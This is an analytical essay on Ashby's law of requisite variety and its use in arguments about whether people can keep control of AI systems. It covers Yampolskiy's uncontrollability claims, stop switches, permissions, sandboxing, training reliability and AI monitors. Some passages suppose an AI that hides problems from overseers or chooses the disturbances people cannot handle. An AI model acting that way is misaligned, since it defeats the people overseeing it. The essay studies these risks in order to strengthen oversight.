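The full inequality already accounts for the bowl through its term for repeated outcomes, so the criticism applies more to the slogan and the shortened law than to the theorem. Dewhurst also grants that requisite variety is one strategy among others and may suit certain control situations. That is a fair description of adding responses, but the inequality holds for every table that meets its assumptions, whichever strategy the designer chooses.

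### Many small responses and one large one

Even a correct count of responses can mislead if the regulator has many parts. Bar-Yam (2004), in *Multiscale variety in complex systems*, pointed out that Ashby's law leaves out the components of a system and how they must act together. He proposed a multiscale law of requisite variety, which includes both the number of responses and the scale of each, meaning the number of units that act together. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* illustrates scale with the stock market. When one investor sells a few shares for private reasons, the behaviour is small in scale. In a panic, thousands sell together. An observer needs less information to describe the panic, because each investor's action can be inferred from the others', but the panic's effect on the market is much larger.

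*A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity and the Multi-Scale Law of Requisite Variety* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2025) gives the example of two people who cannot cooperate. Between them they have plenty of variety, since they can move many different objects separately, but it is at the wrong scale for moving a couch, which needs both of them at once.

A small calculation shows how to detect this using the theory. Suppose two people can each push left or right with equal probability, so that each has 1 bit of variety. Complexity at scale 1 is the entropy of their joint behaviour. Complexity at scale 2 is the information they share, or how much one person's direction reveals about the other's. The tasks also have complexity. Two separate boxes may each need pushing in either direction, while a couch needs both people to push the same way.

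| Pair or task | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who push independently | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| People who always push the same way | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two boxes, with unrelated directions | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| One couch | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Under the multiscale law, a system can match its environment only if its complexity is at least as great as the environment's at every scale. The independent pair have 2 bits in total and the couch has 1, so they pass Ashby's test but fail at scale 2. The pair who always push together can manage the couch but fail at scale 1 with the boxes.

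The proof uses Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's definition of matching, in which a system matches its environment if the state of each component reveals which demand that component faced. The states of two matching components therefore reveal both demands, so if the demands are correlated, the components' behaviour must be at least as strongly correlated. The two people moving the couch face the same demand, so their demands share 1 bit, and they cannot both meet them if their movements share no information. For larger systems, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam divide the components into more and more groups and make this comparison at each division.

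The independent pair fail even though "both push left" is one of their four possible responses, because nothing makes them do it when it is needed. They push in the same direction only by chance, half the time. With ten people, the chance that they all push the same way falls to 1 in 512.

Both rows for the pairs add up to 2 bits, as required by what Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam call the sum rule: the complexities at all scales add up to the sum of the components' individual complexities. Coordination that adds complexity at larger scales therefore reduces it at smaller ones. The 2022 preprint of their paper applies the rule to a hierarchy of seven people, with a leader, two subordinates and two more people under each subordinate. If each person's behaviour has 3 bits of complexity, there are 21 bits to distribute. When everyone copies the leader exactly, the group has 3 bits at every scale from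 1 to 7. It can act with the strength of seven people, but its range of actions is no wider than the leader's alone. If all seven acted independently, the group would have 21 bits at scale 1 and none at any larger scale. If the leader passes down some instructions and leaves other decisions to the subordinates, the group falls between these two cases.

The human body needs both arrangements. *Special Operations Forces* (Norman and Bar-Yam, 2016) contrasts the muscles with the immune system. A single muscle fibre produces almost no force, so a limb moves only when many fibres contract together, and they can't do anything else while contracting. Immune cells act largely independently, so they can deal with many different microbes in different tissues at the same time. Neither system can do the other's job, whether that is catching a baseball or killing a bacterium. It would make little sense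 to conclude that whichever has more variety controls the body.

Norman and Bar-Yam recommend that special forces be free to make many decisions locally. Commanders at the top of a military hierarchy receive summaries that leave out local detail, and they send down orders that many people carry out together. This works well against a large, uniform threat but badly against many small threats that differ from place to place, where the missing details matter. The recommendation depends on an analogy between societies and living tissue, so it is much less certain than the mathematics. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam argue that a single national education policy will fail towns with different needs, but that towns will also fail if each sets its own policy on international trade, because trade policy requires coordination between them.

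These comparisons can show that a system is unsuited to its environment, but not that it is suited. For example, two people who always push together have the right complexity for the couch at both scales, even if they push it left every time it should go right.

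## How has the law been applied to the control of AI?

Applying the law of requisite variety to AI means deciding which part of a situation is the regulator, what counts as a disturbance and which outcomes are acceptable. An AI system can take more than one of these roles. In *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence* (2015), the regulator is the AI agent, and the disturbances are the problems it meets in the world. The paper considers whether a brain or an AI agent can take on enough different states to deal with these problems. It counts only states that depend on the agent's surroundings, because any agent could produce a great deal of variety by making noise. A positive answer would show that AI can cope with the world, but not whether people can cope with AI, because for that question the people are the regulator.

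Four other applications do make people the regulator, but they differ about the disturbances and the standard of success.

| Application | Regulator | Disturbances | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete control of a superintelligence | Humanity | Anything the system might do | Safety and human control together, with certainty |
| Supervision by answering queries | A team of people | Situations in which the AI system is unsure what to do | Every decision turns out acceptably |
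| Protection of human thought | People and their institutions | What AI systems add to the human environment | People's beliefs and values stay their own |
| Pursuit of human goals | The people and tools working towards a goal | Anything that gets in the way, including AI | People reliably reach the goals they set |

### Complete control of a superintelligence

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". Computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before investing in a solution, and he complains that nobody has done this for AI. He concentrates on what he takes to be the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He accepts that a fixed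 program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable, because someone can verify its source code. The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the definition, the focus on the worst case and the conclusion that AI can become safer but never 100 per cent safe.

Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an instruction and takes the passenger to the gym, because it calculates that a workout would be good for them. Yampolskiy argues that none of these types can guarantee both safety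 and human control.

In his proof about explicit control, Yampolskiy imagines someone ordering the system to disobey. He argues that anything the system does next violates the order. In Ashby's terms, the controller has asked for an outcome that is not in the table of possible outcomes. This shows that some orders are impossible to carry out, but a person who never gives such an order loses no control. For delegated control, Yampolskiy argues that a machine acting on what a wiser future humanity would want would serve that humanity's values, not those of people alive now.

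Yampolskiy cites the law of requisite variety after the two proofs, neither of which uses it. It appears among impossibility results from other fields that he offers as further evidence, alongside the theorem that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. He presents this evidence mainly as quotations, which he warns readers he had to cherry-pick.

Several of the quotations are about limits on information. In one, Ashby explains that an error-controlled regulator, such as a thermostat, can never be perfect because removing all error would cut off its only information about the disturbances. In another, he applies the law to human intelligence. Intelligence tests ask people to select the right answers from a set of possible ones, so intelligence measured this way cannot exceed a person's capacity to take in information and act on it. Yampolskiy also quotes Touchette and Lloyd's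 result on feedback control, which states that each bit of information a device gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without that information.

These limits apply to ordinary machines as well as to superintelligence. An imperfect thermostat may still keep a room between 18 and 20°C every night of the winter, which is all the household wanted. Touchette and Lloyd's result also allows for measures that need no information, such as the tortoise's shell. The quoted results don't include the estimates needed to show from the law that people will fail to control an AI system: how much variety the system produces, how much of it people's responses can remove, and how much variety in the outcomes people can tolerate.

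Yampolskiy replies that tolerance makes no sense when a single failure could end humanity, and that with existential impacts there is no such thing as partial safety. This is a good reason to distrust averages. A disturbance with a probability of one in a million adds only about 0.00002 bits to the entropy of the disturbances, so a regulator that ignored it would still look almost perfect by that measure. The counting form of the law avoids the problem because a rare catastrophe takes up a row of the table like any other disturbance. High stakes mean that people must have a suitable response to every dangerous row, but the same response can suit more than one row.

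Yampolskiy's conclusion is also less absolute than the word "uncontrollable" suggests. He allows that people could trade some of a system's capability for some control, and that such a system might be very beneficial and carry only a limited risk, but he rules out a guarantee. Ashby, in a passage that Yampolskiy reproduces, denied that his law was depressing. He compared it to the conservation of energy, which at first seemed only to forbid perpetual motion but proved very valuable to engineers. He hoped that knowing the limit would push scientists towards new strategies for complex systems.

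### From the law to uncontrollability

An argument that leads from the law to the conclusion that people cannot control a more capable AI system would go like this:

1. People control an AI system only if they have a suitable response to everything it might do.
2. An AI system more capable than people can behave in more distinct ways than people can respond to in the time available.
3. Each distinct behaviour of the system needs its own distinct human response. (This premise carries the weight of the argument.)
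4. From 2 and 3, the system can behave in at least one way to which people have no suitable response.
5. From 1 and 4, people do not control the system.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 3 brings in the strong version of Ashby's law and resembles Gershenson's general statement of the law. Gershenson also proposes a "law of requisite complexity", by which a controller must be at least as complex as the system it tries to control. This second law has exceptions, since a fence is less complex than a bull but can keep it in a field. Without exceptions, it would mean that people could not control an AI system more complex than themselves.

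A regulator can have a suitable response to every disturbance without having a different one for each, as in Ashby's table of five disturbances. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* first says that a regulator can reach safety if, for every disturbance, at least one action leads to safety, and soon after describes a perfect controller as having as much variety as the disturbances. Only the second requirement supports premise 3.

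When outcomes can repeat and more than one is acceptable, the law requires c ≥ m / (k × a). Suppose an AI system can behave in a million distinct ways and people have 100 responses. Premise 3 implies that at least 999,900 behaviours have no suitable response. The law implies only that k × a must be at least 10,000, so that each response can deal with 10,000 behaviours on average. Whether people have responses with such a wide effect, such as switching the system off, depends on the system and its surroundings, not on the law.

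The conclusion would still follow from a weaker premise, that the behaviours needing separate responses outnumber the responses people have. For instance, if a system could sabotage a thousand programs in ways that each needed a different repair, 100 repairs would be too few, even if a single measure dealt with its other 999,000 behaviours. The weaker premise is consistent with the law, but it is a claim about a particular system, and someone would have to count the behaviours that need separate responses to support it.

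Premise 2 also needs support, because a more capable system doesn't necessarily have more variety. A champion and a beginner facing the same chess position might both have thirty legal moves, but the champion will seriously consider only a few, so the champion's effective variety is smaller. This fits Ashby's description of intelligence as the power to select the right answer from the wrong ones. The champion is still hard to beat, because a beginner who can't tell which moves are good has to prepare for all of them. Outside board games, greater capability often adds options, as when a system learns to write software that nobody else can write. The difference in variety may still be much larger or smaller than the difference in skill.

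Premise 1 requires a response to everything the system might do, including things it never will do. Ashby's anti-aircraft gunners didn't have to prepare for aeroplanes that jump across the sky, and people likewise don't need responses to behaviours that training reliably prevents. In Yampolskiy's worst case, though, the system rewrites itself and may not keep the constraints its designers gave it. The disagreement is about how well people can know an AI system's constraints, which again can't be worked out from the law.

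### People answering an AI system's questions

Another application, from online discussion among AI safety researchers, starts with much kinder assumptions. It also has a formal definition that avoids premise 3. Let Δ be the set of possible disturbances and A the set of possible responses. For a disturbance δ and a response α, let f(δ, α) be 1 if the outcome is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. A set of responses B controls a set of disturbances Σ if

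for every σ in Σ, there is some b in B with f(σ, b) = 1.

The requisite variety of Σ is then the size of the smallest set of responses that controls it. For Ashby's table of five disturbances, with outcome *a* as the target, the requisite variety is two.

This number is the exact requirement for a given table, while m / (k × a) is only a lower bound. The clock table from earlier, where the outcome is (d − r) mod 6, shows the difference. If the acceptable outcomes are 0 and 1, the bound is 6/2 = 3, and three responses (0, 2 and 4) are enough. If the acceptable outcomes are 0 and 2, the bound is still 3, but the regulator needs four responses. Each response then handles either two even disturbances or two odd ones, and there are three of each, so the even and odd disturbances need two responses each.

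The application to AI imagines a group of people monitoring a general AI system at work. The system reports truthfully and is perfect at spotting potential problems. Whenever it is unsure about a decision, it asks the people, and the disturbance is the state the system is in when it asks. The load on the people could develop in four ways:

- The variety of the questions grows faster than people can think. They lose control even though the system wants them to have it.
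- The variety grows, but people enhance their own mental capacity and keep up.
- The system becomes more complex, but the number of important decisions that people have to make in a given time stays about the same. This would be very lucky.
- People need to convey only a finite amount of information about what they want, after which the system can carry on without them.

The last possibility depends on how long a description of human wishes has to be. The description may be fairly short if the system's concepts are close to human ones. Otherwise, it might need as much data as an emulation of a human brain, and the system might have to consult real or simulated people before every major decision.

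Suppose, for illustration, that the system asks 100 questions a day at first, the number doubles each year, and the team can answer 800 a day. The team reaches its limit after three years. Doubling the team's speed once through enhancement gains only one more year. To keep up indefinitely, people would have to keep doubling their speed every year, or the number of questions would have to stop growing.

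The variety of the questions depends on how much the right answers vary, not only on how many questions there are. If the right answer is always "no", people can leave a standing instruction. If it is "no" 95 per cent of the time and "yes" otherwise, the answers have an entropy of about 0.29 bits each, or roughly 230 bits for 800 questions. That is very little to transmit, but people have to read 800 reports to find the forty that deserve a "yes". They may therefore run out of time to understand the questions long before the range of answers they can give becomes a limit.

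One objection is that a system this honest and perceptive has already done most of the regulating. If it can recognise every potential problem, perhaps it can also sort them into a few types and ask about each type once. But sorting them requires judging which differences matter to people, which is part of what the system was supposed to ask them. People with no time to answer each question may have no time to check the sorting either.

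An unanswered question also may not mean a loss of control. If the system waits for an answer, too many questions only cause a delay. A delay does less harm to a company choosing next year's products than to an electricity grid with a fault spreading through it. Still, the example isolates the problem of capacity. People could lose control of a system that never deceives or resists them, just because they are too slow. The result has little bearing on a system that conceals the problems it finds, because people never receive the questions.

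### AI systems as a disturbance to human thought

AI systems can also affect people who aren't supervising them. Ashby wrote that a species continues to exist mainly because its members block disturbances from reaching its gene-pattern. They take in some of the variety around them as information and use it to block the rest, as when an animal sees a predator and hides. An application from online discussion extends this to human thought. If people are surrounded by advanced AI systems, these systems are a source of disturbances, and people need a correction channel with enough capacity to prevent unwanted effects on their thinking.

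The idea is part of a broader view in which people and AI systems control each other. Suppose a manager sets the rules for an AI assistant that plans staff rotas, and every morning chooses one of three plans that the assistant offers. The assistant determines which plans the manager sees, and over several months the manager may forget that others were possible. Counting the manager's powers over the assistant would miss this influence, because the assistant has it without breaking any rule.

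Success is hard to define in this case. When Ashby's law is matched to Shannon's theorem, the regulator "transmits" a constant, and any change counts as noise. A person whose opinions never changed would then be perfectly regulated, but most people want to change their minds when they hear a good argument. Ashby's treatment of moving targets helps a little. People could try to keep their beliefs close to what they would believe after careful reflection, instead of holding them fixed.

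In Ashby's diagram, the controller chooses the target, which is the set of acceptable outcomes, and disturbances do not affect that choice. But if AI systems influence what people want, the disturbances also reach the controller. A regulator could then keep every outcome within the target even though the AI systems had changed the target itself.

There is some evidence that automated systems can have lasting effects on opinion. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2023 field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues with about 5,000 users of the social media platform X. Switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. The experiment doesn't show that users lacked the variety to resist this effect, since they may not have wanted to resist it or may not have noticed it. To apply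 the law, one would first have to decide which changes of opinion count as disturbances, and people with different politics might disagree.

### Keeping control of what people care about

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin, Chiodo, Müller and Snell, says that discussions of AI often leave unclear what people would lose. Many of these discussions are about losing control of the AI system itself. The paper instead defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which will happen anyway, and nobody controls a lottery by buying a ticket. A goal is a set of desired states of the world, much like Ashby's acceptable set. The paper calls whoever sets the goal an "entity" and whatever the entity uses to reach it a "system". These resemble Ashby's controller and regulator,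 except that the two may overlap, as when a teacher sets a goal for a class and also does the teaching.

Requisite variety is one of four proposed requirements for control. The others are the ability to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough agreement between the goals of the different parts of the system. People could meet all four without directing every AI system, just as a shepherd with a sheepdog has meaningful control of a flock without commanding each sheep.

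People can also lose control in this sense without an AI system gaining any. A company that can easily answer one request for information may be unable to answer a thousand before the legal deadline. Chin and colleagues point out that AI makes fake evidence cheap to produce, while courts still find it expensive to check. AI has also made low-quality research papers easy to mass-produce, and they have overwhelmed existing checks. The AI systems in these cases don't need to be very capable or have a plan. They increase the number and variety of disturbances that courts and journals have to handle with their existing staff.

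A system's intrinsic variety is what it can do, and its effective variety is what it will do. The difference explains why having resources may not help. In 2014, the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so it had to rely on the French and Italians when an incident occurred outside them. Its aircraft could have flown at night, but its effective variety then was zero. A guard who passes a door once every three minutes may leave an intruder two and a half minutes to force it open. Chin and colleagues also describe an army that has plenty of troops and guns but cannot move them to the right place in time. In each case, more equipment would help little unless someone also changed the schedule, the route or the deployment.

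Adopting AI can raise or lower an organisation's variety. In 2024, the payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. It resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Klarna cut back its hiring, but service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company began recruiting people again. Chin and colleagues see this as a loss of requisite variety. Their interpretation is plausible, because an assistant can handle many conversations but only a few kinds. But this is one company's experience, and nobody counted the kinds of query that each arrangement could handle.

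Chin and colleagues apply the same idea to humanity as a whole. By late 2025, three companies held an estimated 88 per cent of the market for supplying large language models to businesses that build on them. Chin and colleagues worry that many organisations will make the same mistakes at the same time, where human decision-makers would have made different ones. If three advisers each miss a certain danger one time in a hundred, all three will miss it one time in a million if their errors are independent, but one time in a hundred if they are copies of one another. Market share is only a rough guide to how similar organisations' decisions will be, since two firms can use the same model with different staff, data and instructions. As one remedy, Chin and colleagues suggest obligations that increase with a company's importance to the whole system, like those regulators already impose on the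 largest banks.

Designers of AI systems also face a trade-off between control and variety. Chin and colleagues argue that forcing one part of a system to follow another's goals usually reduces its effective variety, because it rules out some responses. For example, drivers can't avoid a closed road if their delivery company dictates every turn. Yampolskiy says that a superintelligence facing nearly infinite possibilities would have to create new knowledge to have the variety that safety requires. The freedom to find new responses could also let it find new ways to cause harm. The law doesn't make this trade-off inevitable in every case, because a constraint that removes only harmful responses leaves all the useful ones available. Avoiding the trade-off in practice depends on whether designers can write such a constraint.

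Chin and colleagues sometimes state the law too strongly, saying that a system's effective variety must meet the variety of the environment. This is false for tables with repeated outcomes. Their own diagram of the law is more accurate, since it shows a system that achieves its goals while responding to only some of the variety in its environment. They could also reply that they count only things that obstruct a goal as disturbances, which would exclude many differences that need no response.

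The breadth of Chin and colleagues' concept of variety is harder to defend. It includes the power of a heater, the length of a fire hose, a political party's advertising budget and the speed of a decision. They acknowledge that a lack of variety can mean a lack of almost anything, which invites Dewhurst's complaint about tautology. Their discussion of the space shuttle Challenger has this problem. One can say that the rubber seals lacked the variety to cope with cold weather, or that the goal of launching quickly conflicted with the goal of launching safely. They accept both descriptions and think it useful to compare them, since one suggests a better seal and the other a later launch. Used this way, requisite variety is an item on a checklist for investigators and no longer gives a numerical limit that a design could violate.

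The comparison with the shepherd also depends on having a trained dog that does what the shepherd wants, so that the shepherd can ignore how it moves the sheep. If the dog were stronger than the shepherd and had its own plans for the flock, the shepherd could control the flock only by controlling the dog. Chin and colleagues recognise this limit. They describe an extreme case in which AI adds more variety to the environment than any human system can handle, and they accept that no improvement in human systems would be enough against an AI system that could completely undermine human oversight.

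They leave for later work the case in which other parties in the environment react to what an entity does. The omission matters because an AI system, unlike the weather acting on a thermostat, might learn which responses people have. Suppose people can deal with 99 out of 100 possible disturbances. If each disturbance is equally likely, people fail one time in a hundred, but if an opponent knows which one they can't deal with and can choose it, they fail every time.

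## Can a controller with fewer responses than the AI succeed?

People with few responses to an AI system can still satisfy the inequality c ≥ m / (k × a), where c is the number of responses, m is the number of disturbances, k is the number of times an outcome repeats in a column, and a is the number of acceptable outcomes. They can lower m, raise k or a, or use machines to raise c.

| What people do | What changes in the inequality |
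|---|---|
| Use a response that works against many behaviours, such as switching the system off | k rises |
| Limit what the system can do, through permissions or a narrow task | m falls |
| Accept more outcomes | a rises |
| Train the system so that it has no tendency to behave harmfully | m falls, for as long as the training holds |
| Add machines to the regulator | c rises, and so does the amount of information the regulator can take in |

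### A switch against a thousand harmful behaviours

Suppose an AI system can behave in 1,000 harmful ways, and the people in charge can only let it run or stop it. They have two responses, the same variety that BusinessBalls' *The Viable System Model* gives for a light switch. Each behaviour does a different kind of harm if the system runs, but stopping it always leads to the same outcome, "off". "Off" therefore appears 1,000 times in the column for stopping, so k is 1,000. If "off" is the only acceptable outcome, the bound is 1,000 / (1,000 × 1) = 1, so one response is enough, and people can use it without knowing what the system was about to do.

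A system that is always off is useless. If people want useful work from it, the table needs another row, and "off" has to be split into two outcomes, harm prevented and work lost, because they are not equally good.

| What the system is doing | Let it run | Stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work | Work done | Work lost |
| Harmful behaviour 1 | Harm 1 | Harm prevented |
| Harmful behaviour 2 | Harm 2 | Harm prevented |
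| … | … | … |
| Harmful behaviour 1,000 | Harm 1,000 | Harm prevented |

The acceptable outcomes are now "work done" and "harm prevented". Neither column has an acceptable outcome in every row, so people need both responses, but no more. Two responses would still be enough if the system had another thousand harmful behaviours, provided that stopping it prevented those as well.

The difficulty now is telling the rows apart. Identifying which of the 1,001 rows has occurred would take about 10 bits, but choosing between running and stopping takes only 1 bit. That bit has to be correct and arrive in time to prevent the harm. Principia Cybernetica Web points out that a regulator with more actions finds it harder to select the right one. A switch with two positions avoids most of that problem. But somebody still has to distinguish a thousand kinds of harm from useful work, and some of them may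 look very much like useful work.

Suppose people recognise 99 per cent of harmful acts in time. Over 10,000 harmful acts, they will miss about 100. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing none is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. For an even chance of missing none, the miss rate would have to be about one in 14,400, and for a 99 per cent chance, about one in a million. Whether this matters depends on the harm, because a hundred rude emails are a nuisance but a single collapse of the electricity grid could kill people.

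People can usually lower the miss rate by stopping the system on weaker evidence, but then they interrupt more useful work. Suppose the 10,000 harmful acts are mixed with 990,000 useful ones, and people misjudge 1 per cent of each. They will stop 9,900 harmful acts and 9,900 useful ones, so half of their stops will be mistakes. If they then wait for stronger evidence, the miss rate will rise.

The example also assumes that stopping works. If people stop the system a minute after it has deleted a company's records, the records are still gone. A late stop leaves a different kind of damage for each behaviour, so the second column contains 1,000 different outcomes and k falls to 1. Stopping can also cause harm, as switching off an autopilot in mid-air would. A crew who can take over the controls make "off" acceptable again, but only if they have kept up their flying skills.

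Isolating a system by cutting its connections and leaving it running works in a similar way, because the outside world stays the same whatever the system computes. But people usually keep a powerful system running because they want its answers, and every answer they act on lets the system affect the outside world.

A response may also turn out not to be many-to-one. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* retells Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a novice enchants a broom to do his work and cannot make it stop. He chops it in half with a hatchet, but both halves carry on working. Chopping disables any ordinary broom, and the apprentice had no reason to think this one belonged in a different row until he had chopped it.

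### Reducing the variety in advance

Managers face a similar problem with the variety of a market. In 1979, Stafford Beer called his combination of attenuation and amplification "variety engineering." Schwaninger and Ott (2023), in *What is variety engineering and why do we need it?*, describe it as a way to balance outside variety with one's own. For example, a company can divide its market into segments and serve only some of them, while hiring more salespeople and improving its information systems.

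A few restrictions can remove a great deal of variety. In one of Schwaninger and Ott's examples, a caterer has eleven decisions to make, on matters such as products, technologies and regions, with four options for each. This allows 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million, different businesses. Fixing four of the decisions (price level, sales channel, region and approach to competitors) reduces that number by a factor of 256, to 4⁷, or 16,384.

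Permissions can do the same for an AI system. If a system chooses among ten actions at each of ten steps, it has 10¹⁰ possible sequences. Withdrawing permission for five of the actions leaves 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, roughly a thousandth as many. People need no response to the actions that the system can no longer take. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) includes such measures in a "control stack" of ten layers, from computer hardware up to social institutions. Sandboxing, which means running a program in a sealed-off environment, and limits on computing resources belong to one of the lower layers. An advantage of such limits is that they don't depend on what the system is trying to do.

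Permissions are less effective when people want a system to do many kinds of work. The 9.8 million remaining sequences may include harmful ones, and the excluded sequences may include useful ones. According to shiftN's *Systems Library*, Beer similarly thought that modern societies reduced variety by default, which limited individual freedom, and hardly debated making their regulators more capable instead. A firm that restricts an AI system gives up work rather than freedom, but it too may prefer better supervision to tighter restrictions.

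People can also reduce the variety they see without reducing the variety that affects them. Beer warned that "the lethal variety attenuator is sheer ignorance" (quoted by BusinessBalls). Suppose a dashboard summarises the thousand harmful behaviours, and all the useful work, with a red or green light. Its reader has only two cases to consider, but the system can still behave in as many ways as before. The summary is good if the light turns red for every behaviour that requires a stop. If the light is sometimes green for those behaviours, the reader can't compensate by watching it more closely.

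### Accepting more outcomes

Ashby sets an exercise about a butler who knows that one of three guests is coming to dinner, but not which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can satisfy any of them with two drinks, since sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B. If Mr C accepted only brandy, the butler could not satisfy him from the same cellar.

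A controller can deliberately relax its requirements. Ashby notes that an ecologist who can take in only so much information may achieve only a fraction of the control he wants, and has to choose which fraction. He might control viral infections and leave bacterial ones alone. Suppose 990 of the AI system's 1,000 harmful behaviours cause minor damage that people can repair, and the other ten cause damage they cannot repair. If people tolerate the 990 and repair the damage afterwards, they have to recognise only ten behaviours in time.

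Under the inequality, any addition to the acceptable set counts as an improvement. A controller who accepted every outcome would need no regulator, but the damage would be just as bad. Tolerance therefore works only if people can live with the outcomes they accept. They may also misjudge how small harms add up. If each of the 990 minor behaviours occurs once a day and takes an hour to fix, the repairs need more than a hundred people working full time.

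### Training the system to behave well

In Ashby's table of five disturbances and four responses, the response γ produces outcome a against every disturbance but the fifth. Ashby asks how the regulator could simplify its play if its opponent never played the fifth. It could play γ every time, so it would need only one response and no information about the disturbance.

Developers who train an AI system to be honest and careful are trying to create a similar situation. Unlike restricting permissions, which removes an action, training leaves the action available but makes the system unlikely to take it. This helps when harmful and useful behaviour require the same abilities. For instance, a system that maintains a bank's software must be able to change it, and no list of permissions could allow every good change while forbidding every bad one.

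The weakness is that the fifth row is still in the table, so if the opponent does play 5, γ produces b, and a regulator that has stopped looking won't notice. People therefore need to know how reliable the training is. Suppose testers run 3,000 trials and see no harmful act. If the trials are independent and resemble real use, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the system acts harmfully less than once in 1,000 times. Over a million tasks, that rate would still allow up to 1,000 harmful acts. Perrier complains that much of the evidence for AI safety applies only to the test conditions, with no proof that it holds more widely. A guarantee about a system's outputs would have to allow for both randomness in those outputs and errors that remain after training.

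Incentives can also prevent disturbances. Schwaninger and Ott describe a factory that takes clean water from a river and releases dirty water downstream, an example Schwaninger learned from Beer. An inspector might have to look for many pollutants. Beer would instead make the factory take in its water downstream of its waste pipe, so that it is the first to suffer from its own pollution. The authority then has to check only the positions of the two pipes. Schwaninger and Ott also state the strong version of Ashby's law, but the factory is a good counterexample to it.

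They admit that the factory is an ideal case. The scheme would fail if the waste harmed fish but not the factory's machinery, or if the factory could clean its incoming water more cheaply than its waste. The scheme also works only if the authority knows what the factory needs. Using incentives with an AI system would similarly require knowing what the system is trying to achieve.

### Adding machines to the regulator

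Ashby describes a crane that runs on compressed air. An operator who raises a lever one inch with a force of one pound can lift a thousand pounds one inch. The lever moves a small valve, compressed air lifts the load, and the rising load returns the valve to its original position. The operator needs no more lever positions than if the load weighed one pound. A machine can therefore be far stronger than its operator without having more variety than the operator can handle.

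Ashby wanted to do the same for intelligence. In "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956, reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*), he argued that civilisation had grown beyond anyone's understanding and that finding a genius to manage it would not help. He compared hoping for a genius to thinking that the Romans might have solved their engineering problems by breeding stronger slaves. Workmen eventually gained a thousand horsepower by learning to use natural sources of power, and he thought intelligence could be increased in the same way.

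Ashby's view of intelligence as selection suggested how a controller with fewer responses could succeed. A child who doodled for long enough would write down a correct equation along with countless wrong ones, and the ability to reject the wrong ones is what makes someone a mathematician. This kind of selection can happen in two stages, as when a gardener chooses a sieve and the sieve separates the stones from the soil. For example, a man needs a plumber and knows of only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, which is a 1-bit selection. That choice determines the 15.6-bit selection his secretary makes when she finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory.

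The law of requisite variety still holds, because the directory supplies the information the man lacks. Similarly, a stoker can keep a factory running without violating conservation of energy, because most of the energy comes from the coal.

Ashby applied the method to an economic problem. People choose the conditions they want, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. They then connect the economy to a machine that comes to rest only when all three conditions hold. Until then, the machine keeps changing the economy's settings at random, so the two together cannot settle into a state that breaks the conditions. Ashby's homeostat already worked like this. It kept trying settings from a random collection of about 300,000 combinations until four needles were stable in their central positions, and Ashby had not worked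 out beforehand which combinations would succeed.

Random search can take too long to be useful. If an answer has 1,000 components with 100 possible values each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many for any machine to test. But when the components can be settled one at a time, 100,000 tests are enough, which takes a little over a day at one test a second. Ashby had reason to think that social and economic problems could often be divided in this way, but he acknowledged that nobody had explored the question adequately. The trials may also do harm, since a machine that experimented on a real economy would put people out of work whenever it tried a bad setting. Ashby recommended searching in a model because it is faster. It would also be safer, but a setting that works in the model may fail in the real economy.

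People also have to tell the machine what they want, which may take more information than dealing with the disturbances. In an exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby supposes that a controller must send its choices to the outcome at 20 bits a second, and that noise would reach the outcome at 2 bits a second if the regulator did nothing. To transmit all the choices and none of the noise, the regulator has to take in at least 20 bits a second from the controller and only 2 about the noise.

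If people leave out a condition, the machine can't take it into account. A permanent curfew might bring violent crime below ten cases a week, and none of the three conditions forbids one. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* attributes the best-known form of this warning to Norbert Wiener, who compared automatic machines with fables in which someone gives a hasty command and gets something he didn't want. In Ashby's terms, the controller has chosen the wrong acceptable set, and a better amplifier would find the unwanted result sooner.

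### Does the amplifier need a regulator of its own?

An AI monitor that reads everything another AI system does and stops the harmful acts would be an amplifier in Ashby's sense. People would select the monitor, and the monitor would select what to stop. But the monitor can make mistakes, so somebody has to regulate it. If regulating it requires another machine, somebody has to regulate that machine too.

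The regress can end if each check is easier than the work being checked, so that a person can do the last one. A computer may need months to find the two prime factors of a large number, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying them. A person can also check a thermostat by reading a thermometer, without knowing what weather the thermostat has compensated for.

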